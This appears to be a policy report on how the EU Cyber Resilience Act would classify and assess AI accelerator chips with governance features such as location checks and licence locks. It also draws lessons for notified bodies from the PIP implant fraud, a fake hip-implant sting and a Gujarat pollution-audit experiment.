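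Class I also includes application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which companies design fully or partially "to perform a specific function or implement a specific application". A chip built only to run neural networks fits this description well. A graphics processor is harder to classify, because customers also program it for other work, such as weather models and film effects.

Both entries also require the chip's security functions to aim at protecting products, networks or services other than the chip itself. A trusted execution environment that protects cloud customers' work probably meets this condition. Secure boot that protects only the accelerator's own firmware might not, although the regulation lists a "secure boot chain" as an example.

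Class I therefore seems the best guess for an accelerator with a trusted execution environment, but a company selling a general-purpose graphics processor could make a reasonable case for the default category. Its own marketing might weaken that case. According to Sorena, a compliance website, the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 allowed sales materials and technical documents to be used in assessing a product's core functionality. The Commission published its final guidance in July. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the final guidance is non-binding, but authorities and notified bodies are expected to use it to interpret the Act consistently.

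### Tamper resistance and secure elements

Class II includes tamper-resistant microprocessors. These must meet the class I description of a microprocessor, include some protection against tampering, and be designed to withstand attacks at AVA_VAN level 2 or 3, the lower-middle part of the Common Criteria scale for attacker strength. Class II has no entry for ASICs, so adding tamper resistance could move an accelerator into class II if it counts as a microprocessor, but leave it in class I if it counts as an ASIC. Today's accelerators probably don't reach class II in either case because their protection against physical attack is weak, but a future chip with a location feature designed to withstand attacks by its owner might.

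The critical category includes secure elements, as well as products such as tachographs and smart meter gateways. Secure elements are small, hardened processors that store keys and perform cryptographic operations. They must be designed for at least AVA_VAN level 4, and they may be separate chips or part of a larger one. An accelerator could keep its attestation key in a secure element without becoming a critical product itself. The FAQs explain that the same is true of a laptop that contains a secure element.

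How the secure element is assessed could therefore depend on who makes it. If a specialist supplier sells it to the chip company as a separate component, the supplier has to follow the procedure for critical products, which is the strictest in the Act. If the chip company designs its own and sells it only inside the accelerator, nobody places the secure element on the market separately, so it apparently needs no assessment of its own. The chip company must still consider the element's security when assessing the whole product, but the component that protects the key could then receive no outside assessment.

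Servers raise a similar problem, because companies often sell accelerators on boards or inside complete machines, and the regulation has no specific category for servers. A company that supplied only complete servers in the EU might place the whole machine in the default category, even if the accelerator would have been in class I on its own. Minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) show that in June the Commission still listed "who is placing what" on the market among the points in its draft guidance that needed more work.

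### Who assesses each class

One route the Act allows for chips is a European cybersecurity certificate, where one is available. These certificates come from a separate EU certification system based on schemes such as EUCC, which uses the Common Criteria.

| Class | Product that might belong in it | Permitted routes | When self-declaration is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | General-purpose graphics processor, or a complete server | Module A; modules B and C; module H; European certificate | Always |
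| Important, class I | Accelerator with a trusted execution environment | The same as for the default category, with a condition on module A | If the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a certification scheme at "substantial" level or above |
| Important, class II | Accelerator that counts as a tamper-resistant microprocessor | Modules B and C; module H; European certificate at "substantial" level or above | Never |
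| Critical | Secure element sold separately | European certificate if the Commission makes one compulsory; otherwise the class II routes | Never |

Once the Official Journal cites a standard that covers the relevant requirements, a company that follows it in full can assess its own class I accelerator. Until then, the company must use modules B and C or module H, which require a notified body. Notified bodies may therefore assess more accelerators in the Act's first years than later, unless companies choose an outside assessment because their customers want one.

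Under modules B and C, the notified body tests a specimen or has an outside laboratory do so, and it periodically audits how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. But according to the European Commission, the notified body does not assess production, so it would not check how the factory puts a private key into each chip. The FAQs suggest module H, which does cover production, for manufacturers with many product types or frequent updates, so it might appeal to chip companies.

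### What an assessor would examine

Annex I of the Act contains the essential requirements in two parts, one on the product's properties and one on how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. Every manufacturer must meet the vulnerability requirements, but it uses its own risk assessment to decide which product requirements are relevant and must justify any it leaves out.

Several of the Act's requirements overlap with what a governance feature needs. Annex I requires products to control access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and allow security updates. An assessor examining a chip with location verification would therefore have reason to check how the chip stores its key, whether it accepts unsigned firmware, and who can change its settings. A usage meter or a licensing lock would benefit from the same checks, since an attacker who can replace the firmware can defeat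 either.

The assessment could also cover some supporting services. The Act treats remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A licence server that Nvidia designed and ran for its own chips would probably qualify, but one that a government agency developed and ran probably would not. The landmark servers that time a chip's replies could likewise fall outside the notified body's assessment if an independent organisation ran them, as CSET recommends.

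Annex I's data minimisation requirement would limit what a feature could collect. It allows a product to process only the data it needs for its intended purpose, which the manufacturer defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If those documents include location verification, an assessor could hardly object to the chip answering a ping. The assessor could object if the chip also sent the owner's network logs to the manufacturer, since a landmark server can show that the chip is not in China without them.

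Annex I does not require the feature to achieve its policy purpose. An assessor would have no reason to test how often a location check wrongly clears a chip, whether a meter counts operations accurately, or whether a lock stops the chip when its licence expires. A chip whose location feature had never worked could comply with the Act if the broken feature created no cybersecurity risk. A false claim in the sales materials might break other laws, but the notified body would not be responsible for detecting it.

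### The owner as an attacker

The larger difficulty is that the Act mostly aims to protect the owner. Annex I requires products to protect programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised. It also requires them to record relevant internal activity, but to let the user opt out of the recording. If a usage meter counted as this kind of recording, the data-centre operator could switch it off. The chip company would have to argue that the meter was a separate function that the opt-out did not cover.

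The risk assessment allows some flexibility. According to the FAQs, a manufacturer should choose a threat model that reflects the product's intended and foreseeable use, and products for critical infrastructure may need protection against state attackers. A company could include a dishonest owner in its threat model, and the notified body could then ask how the chip resists one. But a company that left the owner out could argue that an owner who tampers with his own chip mainly affects export controls, which the Act does not protect.

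The reporting rules have the same gap. Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities to national computer-security teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act defines such a vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has exploited "without permission of the system owner". If a data-centre company extracts the keys from its own accelerators so that it can move the chips to China, the owner has permitted the extraction, so the definition does not seem to apply. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, which the Act defines without mentioning the owner's permission, and a forged location report might count as one. Even then, the manufacturer's report would go to cybersecurity agencies, which have no duty under the Act to look for the missing chips.

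A chip can comply with the Act even if its owner never installs an update, because compliance is assessed on the assumption that the user maintains the product properly and has installed the necessary security updates. Manufacturers must provide security support for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. During that time, a company must offer a fix for a broken location feature if the flaw is also a security vulnerability, but the Act does not require the owner to install it.

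### Whether a remote lock is a weakness

Annex I requires products to protect the availability of their essential functions, so an assessor of a licensing lock would have to consider what happens if an attacker gains the ability to stop the chips, or if the licensing system fails. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could issue free licences, and perhaps revoke valid ones across thousands of chips. If chips stop whenever they cannot renew a licence, a long network fault could also stop them.

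The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An issuer that declines to renew a licence under terms the buyer has accepted is probably not a cyber threat, but a poorly protected command channel is a vulnerability whatever the buyer has agreed to. A documented lock with strong security could therefore probably pass. A hidden lock would be much harder to defend because the user could not have authorised it.

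Designers can reduce the danger, but some of the precautions weaken the lock. A 30-day grace period would protect a hospital's computing if a licence server failed, but would also give a smuggler 30 days of unlicensed use. Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it does less damage after a mistake, but leaves an unauthorised user with some computing power. Requiring two organisations to sign each licence would make theft harder without helping the smuggler, though the failure of either organisation could stop renewals. A notified body could test whether these precautions work, but it could not determine from the Act how much availability the EU is willing to give up for control.

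A CE mark might not be enough for buyers in Europe anyway. The Act prevents member states from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for access to the market, but according to its recitals, they may restrict products or suppliers on non-technical grounds if they comply with other EU law. A government could argue that another country's power to switch off its data centres is such a ground. The Commission also wants to reduce dependence on suppliers outside the Union, and in June 2026 it adopted a package of measures on chips, cloud computing and AI partly for that reason.

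### Standards and assessors at the end of 2026

The Act's rules for designating notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026. By 8 September, no member state had designated one under the Act, according to *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide that checked the Commission's database. Each designation takes months, according to the guide. Member states are supposed to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the Act applies in full.

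Potential assessors are interested. The European Commission told its expert group in June that about 300 representatives of assessment organisations had attended an event in April, and that every member state planned to rely on accreditation. Participants expected most requests to be for type examination and thought competition for notified bodies could intensify. They also asked whether the bodies could accept test reports from laboratories outside the EU, which would matter to chip companies whose main laboratories are in the United States or Asia.

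The first supporting standard appeared on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 others are to follow, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Under the timetable in the FAQs, the standards organisations were to adopt this standard by 30 August and the product-specific ones by 30 October. Standards for microprocessors, microcontrollers and smartcards were near completion in June, but none appeared before the general one. A standard on the product requirements in Annex I is not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before companies have to comply. Any delay would mean more class I manufacturers need a notified body just as demand peaks.

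ENISA's *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026) describes the staff national authorities might look for. For example, a penetration tester, who looks for flaws by attacking products, could have a master's degree in computer science or electronics, training on specific equipment, and at least a year's work covering three or more relevant evaluations. Much depends on which evaluations count as relevant, since three evaluations of home routers would be poor preparation for extracting a key from an AI accelerator by disturbing its voltage. ENISA acknowledges that its description of technical skills needs much more detail, which it expects harmonised standards to supply.

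Module H is stricter and requires at least one member of the audit team to have experience as an assessor in the relevant product field and technology. ENISA calls this requirement "quite strong", and it could be difficult to meet for AI accelerators because no EU law has required anyone to assess them. National authorities could accept experience with other advanced chips. Evaluators of smartcards and other security chips probably have the closest skills, though they are used to much smaller and simpler products.

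### What legislators would have to change

The AI Act offers no easier route. Its notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification, and a chip is not an AI system merely because it can run one. The Act also places duties on developers whose models exceed a computing threshold, but notified bodies have no role in those duties.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission can add categories of important products or move a category from class I to class II without a new law. It could use this power to require an outside assessment of AI accelerators, normally after a transition of at least 12 months. It would first have to consider criteria such as a product's ability to disrupt or control a large number of other products. A system that issues licences to thousands of chips might meet that criterion more easily than the chips themselves.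 But recategorising a product would change only who assesses it. The notified body would still apply Annex I, which does not require chips to report their location, count operations or enforce a licence.

Adding such a duty would probably require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act or pass a separate law. Besides setting technical thresholds, they would have to:

- define the chips covered, including those that companies sell only inside servers
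- name the owner as an attacker the feature must withstand, and state which of the user's rights to change settings or opt out do not apply to it
- require a notified body to check production, through module D, F or H, instead of relying on module C
- forbid owners to disable the feature, and require manufacturers to report it when they learn that an owner has done so
- give an authority the power to inspect chips in data centres.

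An amendment to the Cyber Resilience Act would be an awkward place for rules on governance features in AI chips, because the Act rests on the EU's power to remove obstacles to trade within its internal market, while national security remains the responsibility of member states. A law meant mainly to stop chips from reaching China might fit better with the EU's export rules, which could use the assessment modules from product law.

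The Act's recitals allow any public or private organisation to set stricter requirements for the products it buys or uses, so buyers do not have to wait for legislation. A publicly funded data centre could make location reports a condition of its next order of accelerators and hire a laboratory to test them. That would cover only the chips in that contract, but it would give assessors some of the experience with AI chips that they now lack.

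## PIP breast implants: a manufacturer that deceived its auditor

An audit under module H is reliable only if the manufacturer follows the same procedures when the auditors are away, and the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did not. From 2002 to 2010 it filled breast implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland kept renewing PIP's certificates.

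### From the first certificate to the inspection of 2010

TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class for medical devices, PIP also had to submit its design. In March 2004, TÜV certified the design, which specified a filling of medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. A criminal investigation later established that PIP had started using a different gel in October 2002, more than a year before TÜV certified the design.

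The industrial gel was seven times cheaper than medical-grade silicone, according to Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017). TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel beforehand. The company also deleted purchases of the gel from its computer records. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), PIP gave the auditors complete design, batch and production documents, all of which referred to the declared gel.

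On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health-products regulator, now called ANSM, visited PIP and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the certified design. TÜV suspended the certificates, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. In 2013, according to the regulator, a court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other managers of fraud and deception. Mas received a four-year prison sentence.

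PIP sold nearly a million of the implants. Estimates of how many women received them range from about 300,000 to 400,000. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* puts the UK number at 47,000, and about 30,000 women were affected in France.

A British review in June 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as usual, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The French regulator counted more than 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 adverse effects, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The gel could cause inflammation, and the French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. More than 18,000 women in France had done so by 2018. Some press reports blamed the gel for cancers, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for ruptures, and the British review did not find that the gel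 was toxic.

### What TÜV had to check

PIP's certificates came under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, which the EU has since replaced. From 2004, PIP's route under the directive was much like today's module H1. TÜV had three main duties:

- assess PIP's quality system for design, manufacturing and final inspection
- examine the design file and decide whether the implant it described met the legal requirements
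- inspect PIP periodically to check that it was applying the approved system.

The directive also allowed a notified body to visit without warning and to test products during those visits, but TÜV never tested a PIP implant. The directive did not generally require a notified body to do either, or to read the manufacturer's purchase records.

An auditor of a quality system checks, for example, whether the company has a procedure for buying gel, whether its staff know the procedure, and whether the documents for a few batches show that they followed it. A laboratory analyses the gel in an implant. An audit can reveal that a factory is badly run before it makes a faulty batch, whereas testing a good implant can't. But the auditor depends heavily on documents that the manufacturer wrote. PIP's documents were consistent with each other, but the company often wasn't using the gel they described.

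### The purchase records

PIP had deleted its purchases of the wrong gel, but it hadn't invented purchases of the right one. Its NuSil purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. That year it made about 20,000 implants of the certified model, as many as in the previous three years together. Anyone comparing the two figures could have seen a problem, using a calculation known as a mass balance:

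gel used = stock at the start + purchases − stock at the end.

If an average implant holds 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes. With no purchases during the year, PIP would have needed all six tonnes of approved gel in stock on 1 January, as much as its output of the previous three years would have required.

TÜV's auditors visited on 24–26 November 2004, when the year without purchases was nearly over. TÜV argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, including other NuSil products, separate the certified model from PIP's other implants, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This reasonably explains missing a small shortfall, but it is not very convincing for a year with no purchases at all. PIP could hide barrels and delete entries, but it couldn't change NuSil's sales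 records, so the auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

### When a notified body must act

In Germany, a woman who had her PIP implants removed on medical advice sued TÜV for €40,000, as DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reported. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body and whether the body could be liable to patients. The EU court answered in February 2017 in *Schmitt* (case C-219/15).

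On the first point, the court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. French courts have since interpreted this as requiring the body to check the devices or the purchase records, or to visit without warning.

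The court held in *Schmitt* that the notified body's role under the directive is meant to protect patients, but that national law decides whether a negligent body owes them compensation. It therefore did not decide whether TÜV was liable. National courts may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make compensation practically impossible to obtain. *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017) explains that the manufacturer remains primarily responsible for a faulty device.

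The ruling also left a circular problem, because a notified body has to read a manufacturer's purchase records only if it already has a warning sign, and at PIP one of the clearest warning signs was in those records.

### Why French and German courts disagreed

After *Schmitt*, the German Federal Court of Justice ruled for TÜV. It held that certifiers may rely on the manufacturer's data and don't have to inspect the quality of medical products themselves, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*. The last German claim failed in September 2023. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims. It mainly argues that a private company with a notified body's limited powers could not have detected a fraud that involved every level of PIP. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French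 Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of that fraud.

TÜV also denies missing a medical warning. It told the French courts that PIP's cumulative rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04%, about average for silicone implants, and rose only at the end of 2009. Doctors reported ruptures to the health authorities, not to TÜV. This is a good answer to the claim that patients' injuries should have alerted TÜV earlier, but it doesn't explain how the auditors missed the purchase figures.

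In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the Cour de cassation faulted the appeal judges for not asking whether PIP's accounts would have shown that its gel purchases bore no relation to its implant sales.

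In a second case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV in 2017 to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to 20,000 women. The Aix court upheld the order in 2021 for 13,456 claimants, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court rejected the claims of 6,205 others because their documents did not prove that they had received the certified model.

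The Cour de cassation confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had breached its duties. Its reasoning avoided the circular problem in *Schmitt*, because the court didn't need to decide whether TÜV's auditors should have opened PIP's purchasing records. The auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had examined those records when they reviewed the purchasing department. The records showed a year without gel purchases, an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it knew an audit was coming.

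The same ruling overturned the order to compensate everyone. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the anomaly that TÜV should have noticed dated from 2004. The Cour de cassation sent this part of the case to an appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions TÜV or the claimants can appeal again. The finding that TÜV was at fault stands, but its total cost is less certain. In one group of 13 women, individual awards ranged from €7,000 to more than €37,000, according to the women's lawyers in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

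The threat of such claims might be a weaker incentive for a notified body that certified AI chips. A woman with a ruptured implant has an injury and a medical bill. If a location feature fails and someone smuggles the chip, the chip's owner may benefit, while the failure undermines a government's export policy. National law might not give anyone a claim for that. A chip law could instead let an authority fine the notified body or withdraw its designation.

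### How chips could depart from a certified design

PIP cheated to save money. A chip company might cheat to keep customers who dislike the governance feature. The contractors that make, package and test its chips could have other reasons, such as saving time on the production line, taking a smuggler's bribe or obeying a government. Most changes they could make would leave a trace in the factory's records or in the finished chip.

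| Departure from the certified design | What an auditor might find in the records | What a laboratory might find in a finished chip |
|---|---|---|
| The factory leaves a debugging port open, which gives the owner access to protected functions | A missing or failed step in the final test log | The open port, with a quick electronic test |
| An employee copies private keys while putting them into chips | An unexplained export from the key equipment, if it keeps a secure log | Nothing, because the chip is unchanged |
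| Faulty or rigged equipment gives several chips the same key | Duplicates in the register of public keys | Nothing from one chip, but a match if the sample includes two with the same key |
| The maker signs a second version of the firmware, with a weaker feature, for one customer | An extra entry in the log of signed firmware | An unapproved fingerprint, if the sample includes that customer's chips |
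| A contractor alters the circuit to add a hidden way around the feature | A difference between the approved layout and the files used in production | The altered circuit, if the laboratory opens the chip and knows where to look |

A quality-system audit could catch many of these departures if they were accidents. If a factory forgot to close a debugging port, for example, its test log would probably show the mistake. But a dishonest manufacturer could falsify the log, as PIP did with its batch documents, and the auditor would then need figures from someone outside the company.

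Chip production offers some. A chip designer usually buys wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many chips, from a separate manufacturer. That manufacturer knows how many it delivered, just as NuSil knew how much gel it had sold. Suppose its deliveries and the test results imply that 100,000 working chips left the factory, but the key equipment issued 103,000 keys. The extra 3,000 keys might belong to chips that failed a later test, or they might be on a smuggler's computer. The auditor would ask to see the failed chips or proof of their destruction.

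The comparison works less well for firmware and keys than for gel. PIP had to buy gel for every implant, but a chip company can write a second firmware version once and install it on any number of chips without buying anything. Copying a key the factory has already issued doesn't change the number of keys issued. The auditor would therefore have to examine the equipment that signs firmware and handles keys, and check that nobody can use it without leaving a permanent record. A safer design has each chip generate its own private key internally, so the factory never holds a copy.

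Firmware is easier to check than gel in one respect, because an assessor can compare it exactly. If the maker supplies the source code and build tools, the notified body can build the firmware itself and calculate its fingerprint. It can then compare that fingerprint with the one any chip reports for the version it runs. To hide a second version, the maker would also have to tamper with the part of the chip that measures the firmware, which is harder than changing the firmware alone.

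### How many chips to test

Testing finished products would have been a cheap way to catch PIP. If half the implants in a large stock contain the wrong gel, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. In general, if a share p of the units is faulty and the assessor tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

assuming that the test always recognises a faulty unit. If 1% of chips depart from the design, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But a company that wanted to help one customer might alter only one chip in a thousand. A sample of 300 would then have a 26% chance of including an altered chip, and the assessor would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

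Checking a signature, a firmware fingerprint or a debugging port takes little time and leaves the chip fit for sale, so an assessor could do it for thousands of chips, or for every chip under module F. Cutting a chip open to compare its circuits with the approved layout destroys it. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, opening 300 would cost $9 million, not counting laboratory work. An assessor would probably run the electronic tests on many chips and open only a few.

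The sample also has to be random. If TÜV had asked PIP to send it five implants, PIP could have filled five with NuSil gel. TÜV would have had to collect the implants itself from a hospital or distributor, or from the production line without warning. Chips altered for a particular customer might go straight from the factory to that customer's data centre, so even a large sample from a distributor's warehouse would miss them. The assessor would need access to the data centre or a way to query its chips remotely.

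Even testing every chip would not reveal a copied key, because the original chip would still work normally. It could also miss a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret command, or a product that detects the test and behaves differently. Audits of key handling and design files are more useful against copied keys and hidden circuits, provided the auditors can arrive unannounced and check the company's figures with its suppliers.

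The EU's 2008 template still makes unannounced visits and product tests optional for a notified body working under module H. After PIP, legislators made both compulsory for high-risk medical devices, and a law on AI chips could do the same.

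## Who chooses, pays and supervises the assessor

Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, so they can take their next product to another one if the last assessment was slow or strict. Concern for its reputation gives a body little reason to be strict, because every notified body's certificate gives the same access to the EU market. PIP might have deceived even an auditor with no reason to please it, so its fraud doesn't show how much this conflict of interest matters. An undercover test of notified bodies and a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India provide better evidence.

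### A fake hip implant

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant, the Changi TMH, and presented it to 14 of the more than 70 notified bodies that then assessed medical devices. The implant was a large metal-on-metal hip, based on a model that had been recalled worldwide. Assessors could find a reason to reject the design in the dossier itself, which included test results showing that the implant produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

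Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One body also changed its fee depending on whether the product passed. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which carries the journal's press release, describes how other bodies responded:

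- An official at ITC, a Czech body, admitted to being on the side of manufacturers and their products, not of patients. ITC later said it complied fully with the law.
- EVPU, a Slovak body, offered to "cross the line" and advise the company, although the law banned notified bodies from consulting for clients they assessed.
- A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.
- Only a few bodies said they would insist on a clinical study, and many couldn't describe what such a study should involve.

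Notified bodies' prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and they also competed on speed and on the success rates they promised. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters posing as a Chinese device company met an organisation in Seoul that offered to help with certification. The organisation comprised three legally separate companies. One did notified-body work and had certified more than 1,000 products for Europe, while the others sold advice on getting approval.

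The test ended before any body issued a final certificate. A spokesman for SGS, another certification company, said it would have caught the problem in its technical review and denied the hip a CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. That may be true of SGS, but it doesn't explain why other bodies provisionally approved a design whose main danger was described in the file. The test is good evidence that a manufacturer could find a lenient assessor, but it can't show how many dangerous products notified bodies approved.

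### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors.

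Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

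| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator rarely followed up reports | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' |

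The researchers also had the colleges repeat some of the readings auditors took under the old system, to compare the two systems. Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit, often by reporting a figure just below it. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from better auditors.

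Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and was now getting more accurate reports.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes reinforce each other. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing an auditor whose work nobody checked. They caution that the results may not hold in other sectors or countries.

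Product certification is harder to check than a pollution audit. A college can repeat a pollution reading within days and compare the two numbers, but a notified body may spend months judging a design. Two honest laboratories could also disagree about whether an attacker can extract a key from a chip, so disagreement between them would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false pollution reading.

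Repeat checks deter less when an assessor has few cases. If a second laboratory repeats a random 20% of the work, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, while a notified body that wrongly certifies three chips has only a 49% chance. The second laboratory would have to repeat more than half the assessments to raise that chance to 89%.

### Medical-device assessors after 2012

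After PIP and the fake hip, the EU supervised medical-device notified bodies more closely. From 2013, experts from the Commission and two other member states joined national authorities in assessing them. The joint assessments mattered because a weak body in one country could issue certificates valid throughout the EU. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years.

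The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since 2021, kept the joint assessments and made unannounced visits compulsory, though it requires only one every five years. It also made existing notified bodies apply for designation again. Manufacturers must now tell a new body if another has refused the same product, or if they withdrew an earlier application before a decision, which makes it harder to shop around. But the EU did not adopt the random assignment or central payment used in the Gujarat experiment, so manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

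National authorities must also reassess each notified body every year, including on site. In July, the European Commission (2026) published the member states' summaries of their monitoring for 2025, so the public can now see some of how authorities do this.

Only 18 bodies had a designation under the new rules in 2020. Some of the others had left the EU system because of Brexit, and many were still waiting for redesignation or had not sought it. The number has since risen, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. The table gives running totals of applications and certificates for the association's members.

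| Year | Designated bodies | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Team-NB's membership grew from 16 bodies to 41 over the same period, so part of the increase in applications and certificates comes from new members. The Commission's surveys cover nearly all the bodies. The latest survey, by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and two partners, received replies from all 53 bodies designated for medical devices, diagnostic tests or both.

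The Commission's surveys suggest that the backlog stopped growing in 2025. By February, notified bodies had received 28,489 applications and issued 12,177 certificates, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027* (Chen, 2026) gives totals of 33,175 and 17,549 for October. The difference between applications and certificates therefore fell from about 16,300 to 15,600, though it somewhat overstates the backlog because it includes refused applications.

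After signing the contract, 60% of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to issue a medical device certificate that covers both the quality system and a product, and another 29% take 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. On average, the manufacturer has the file for 58% of that time, for instance while it answers questions or produces missing evidence.

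The EU had to postpone its deadlines as a result. BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022) reported that more than 17,000 certificates under the old law were due to expire by the end of 2024, and that pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. In March 2023 legislators extended the transition, subject to conditions, to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

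### Better assessment or mainly delay

Manufacturers have good reason to complain about the new system. An official evaluation found that it caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Delay can also harm patients if a useful device reaches hospitals late or its maker gives up on the European market. The extensions kept older devices on sale under their old certificates, which postponed some of the stricter checks the reform was meant to bring.

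Supporters of stricter supervision can cite the same evaluation, which also found improvements in safety and performance, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*. The number of notified bodies may have fallen because the weakest ones left. Manufacturers also cause some of the delay. In the Commission survey that IPN summarised, incomplete paperwork was the main reason for refusing applications, at 39%. Notified bodies reduced their staff in 2025 because they had less work, according to Eglovitch's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026). This suggests that a lack of assessors no longer causes most of the backlog.

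The evidence on delay is much better than the evidence on the quality of assessments. By February 2025 notified bodies had refused 650 applications, about 2% of the total, but 26% of refusals were because the product fell outside the body's designation. These figures don't measure how often assessors find dangerous designs. The number of certificates issued or months taken also doesn't show whether a notified body would now reject the Changi hip. Joint assessments probably removed or improved some of the worst bodies, but measuring the effect would require repeating a sample of assessments or submitting another deliberately flawed file.

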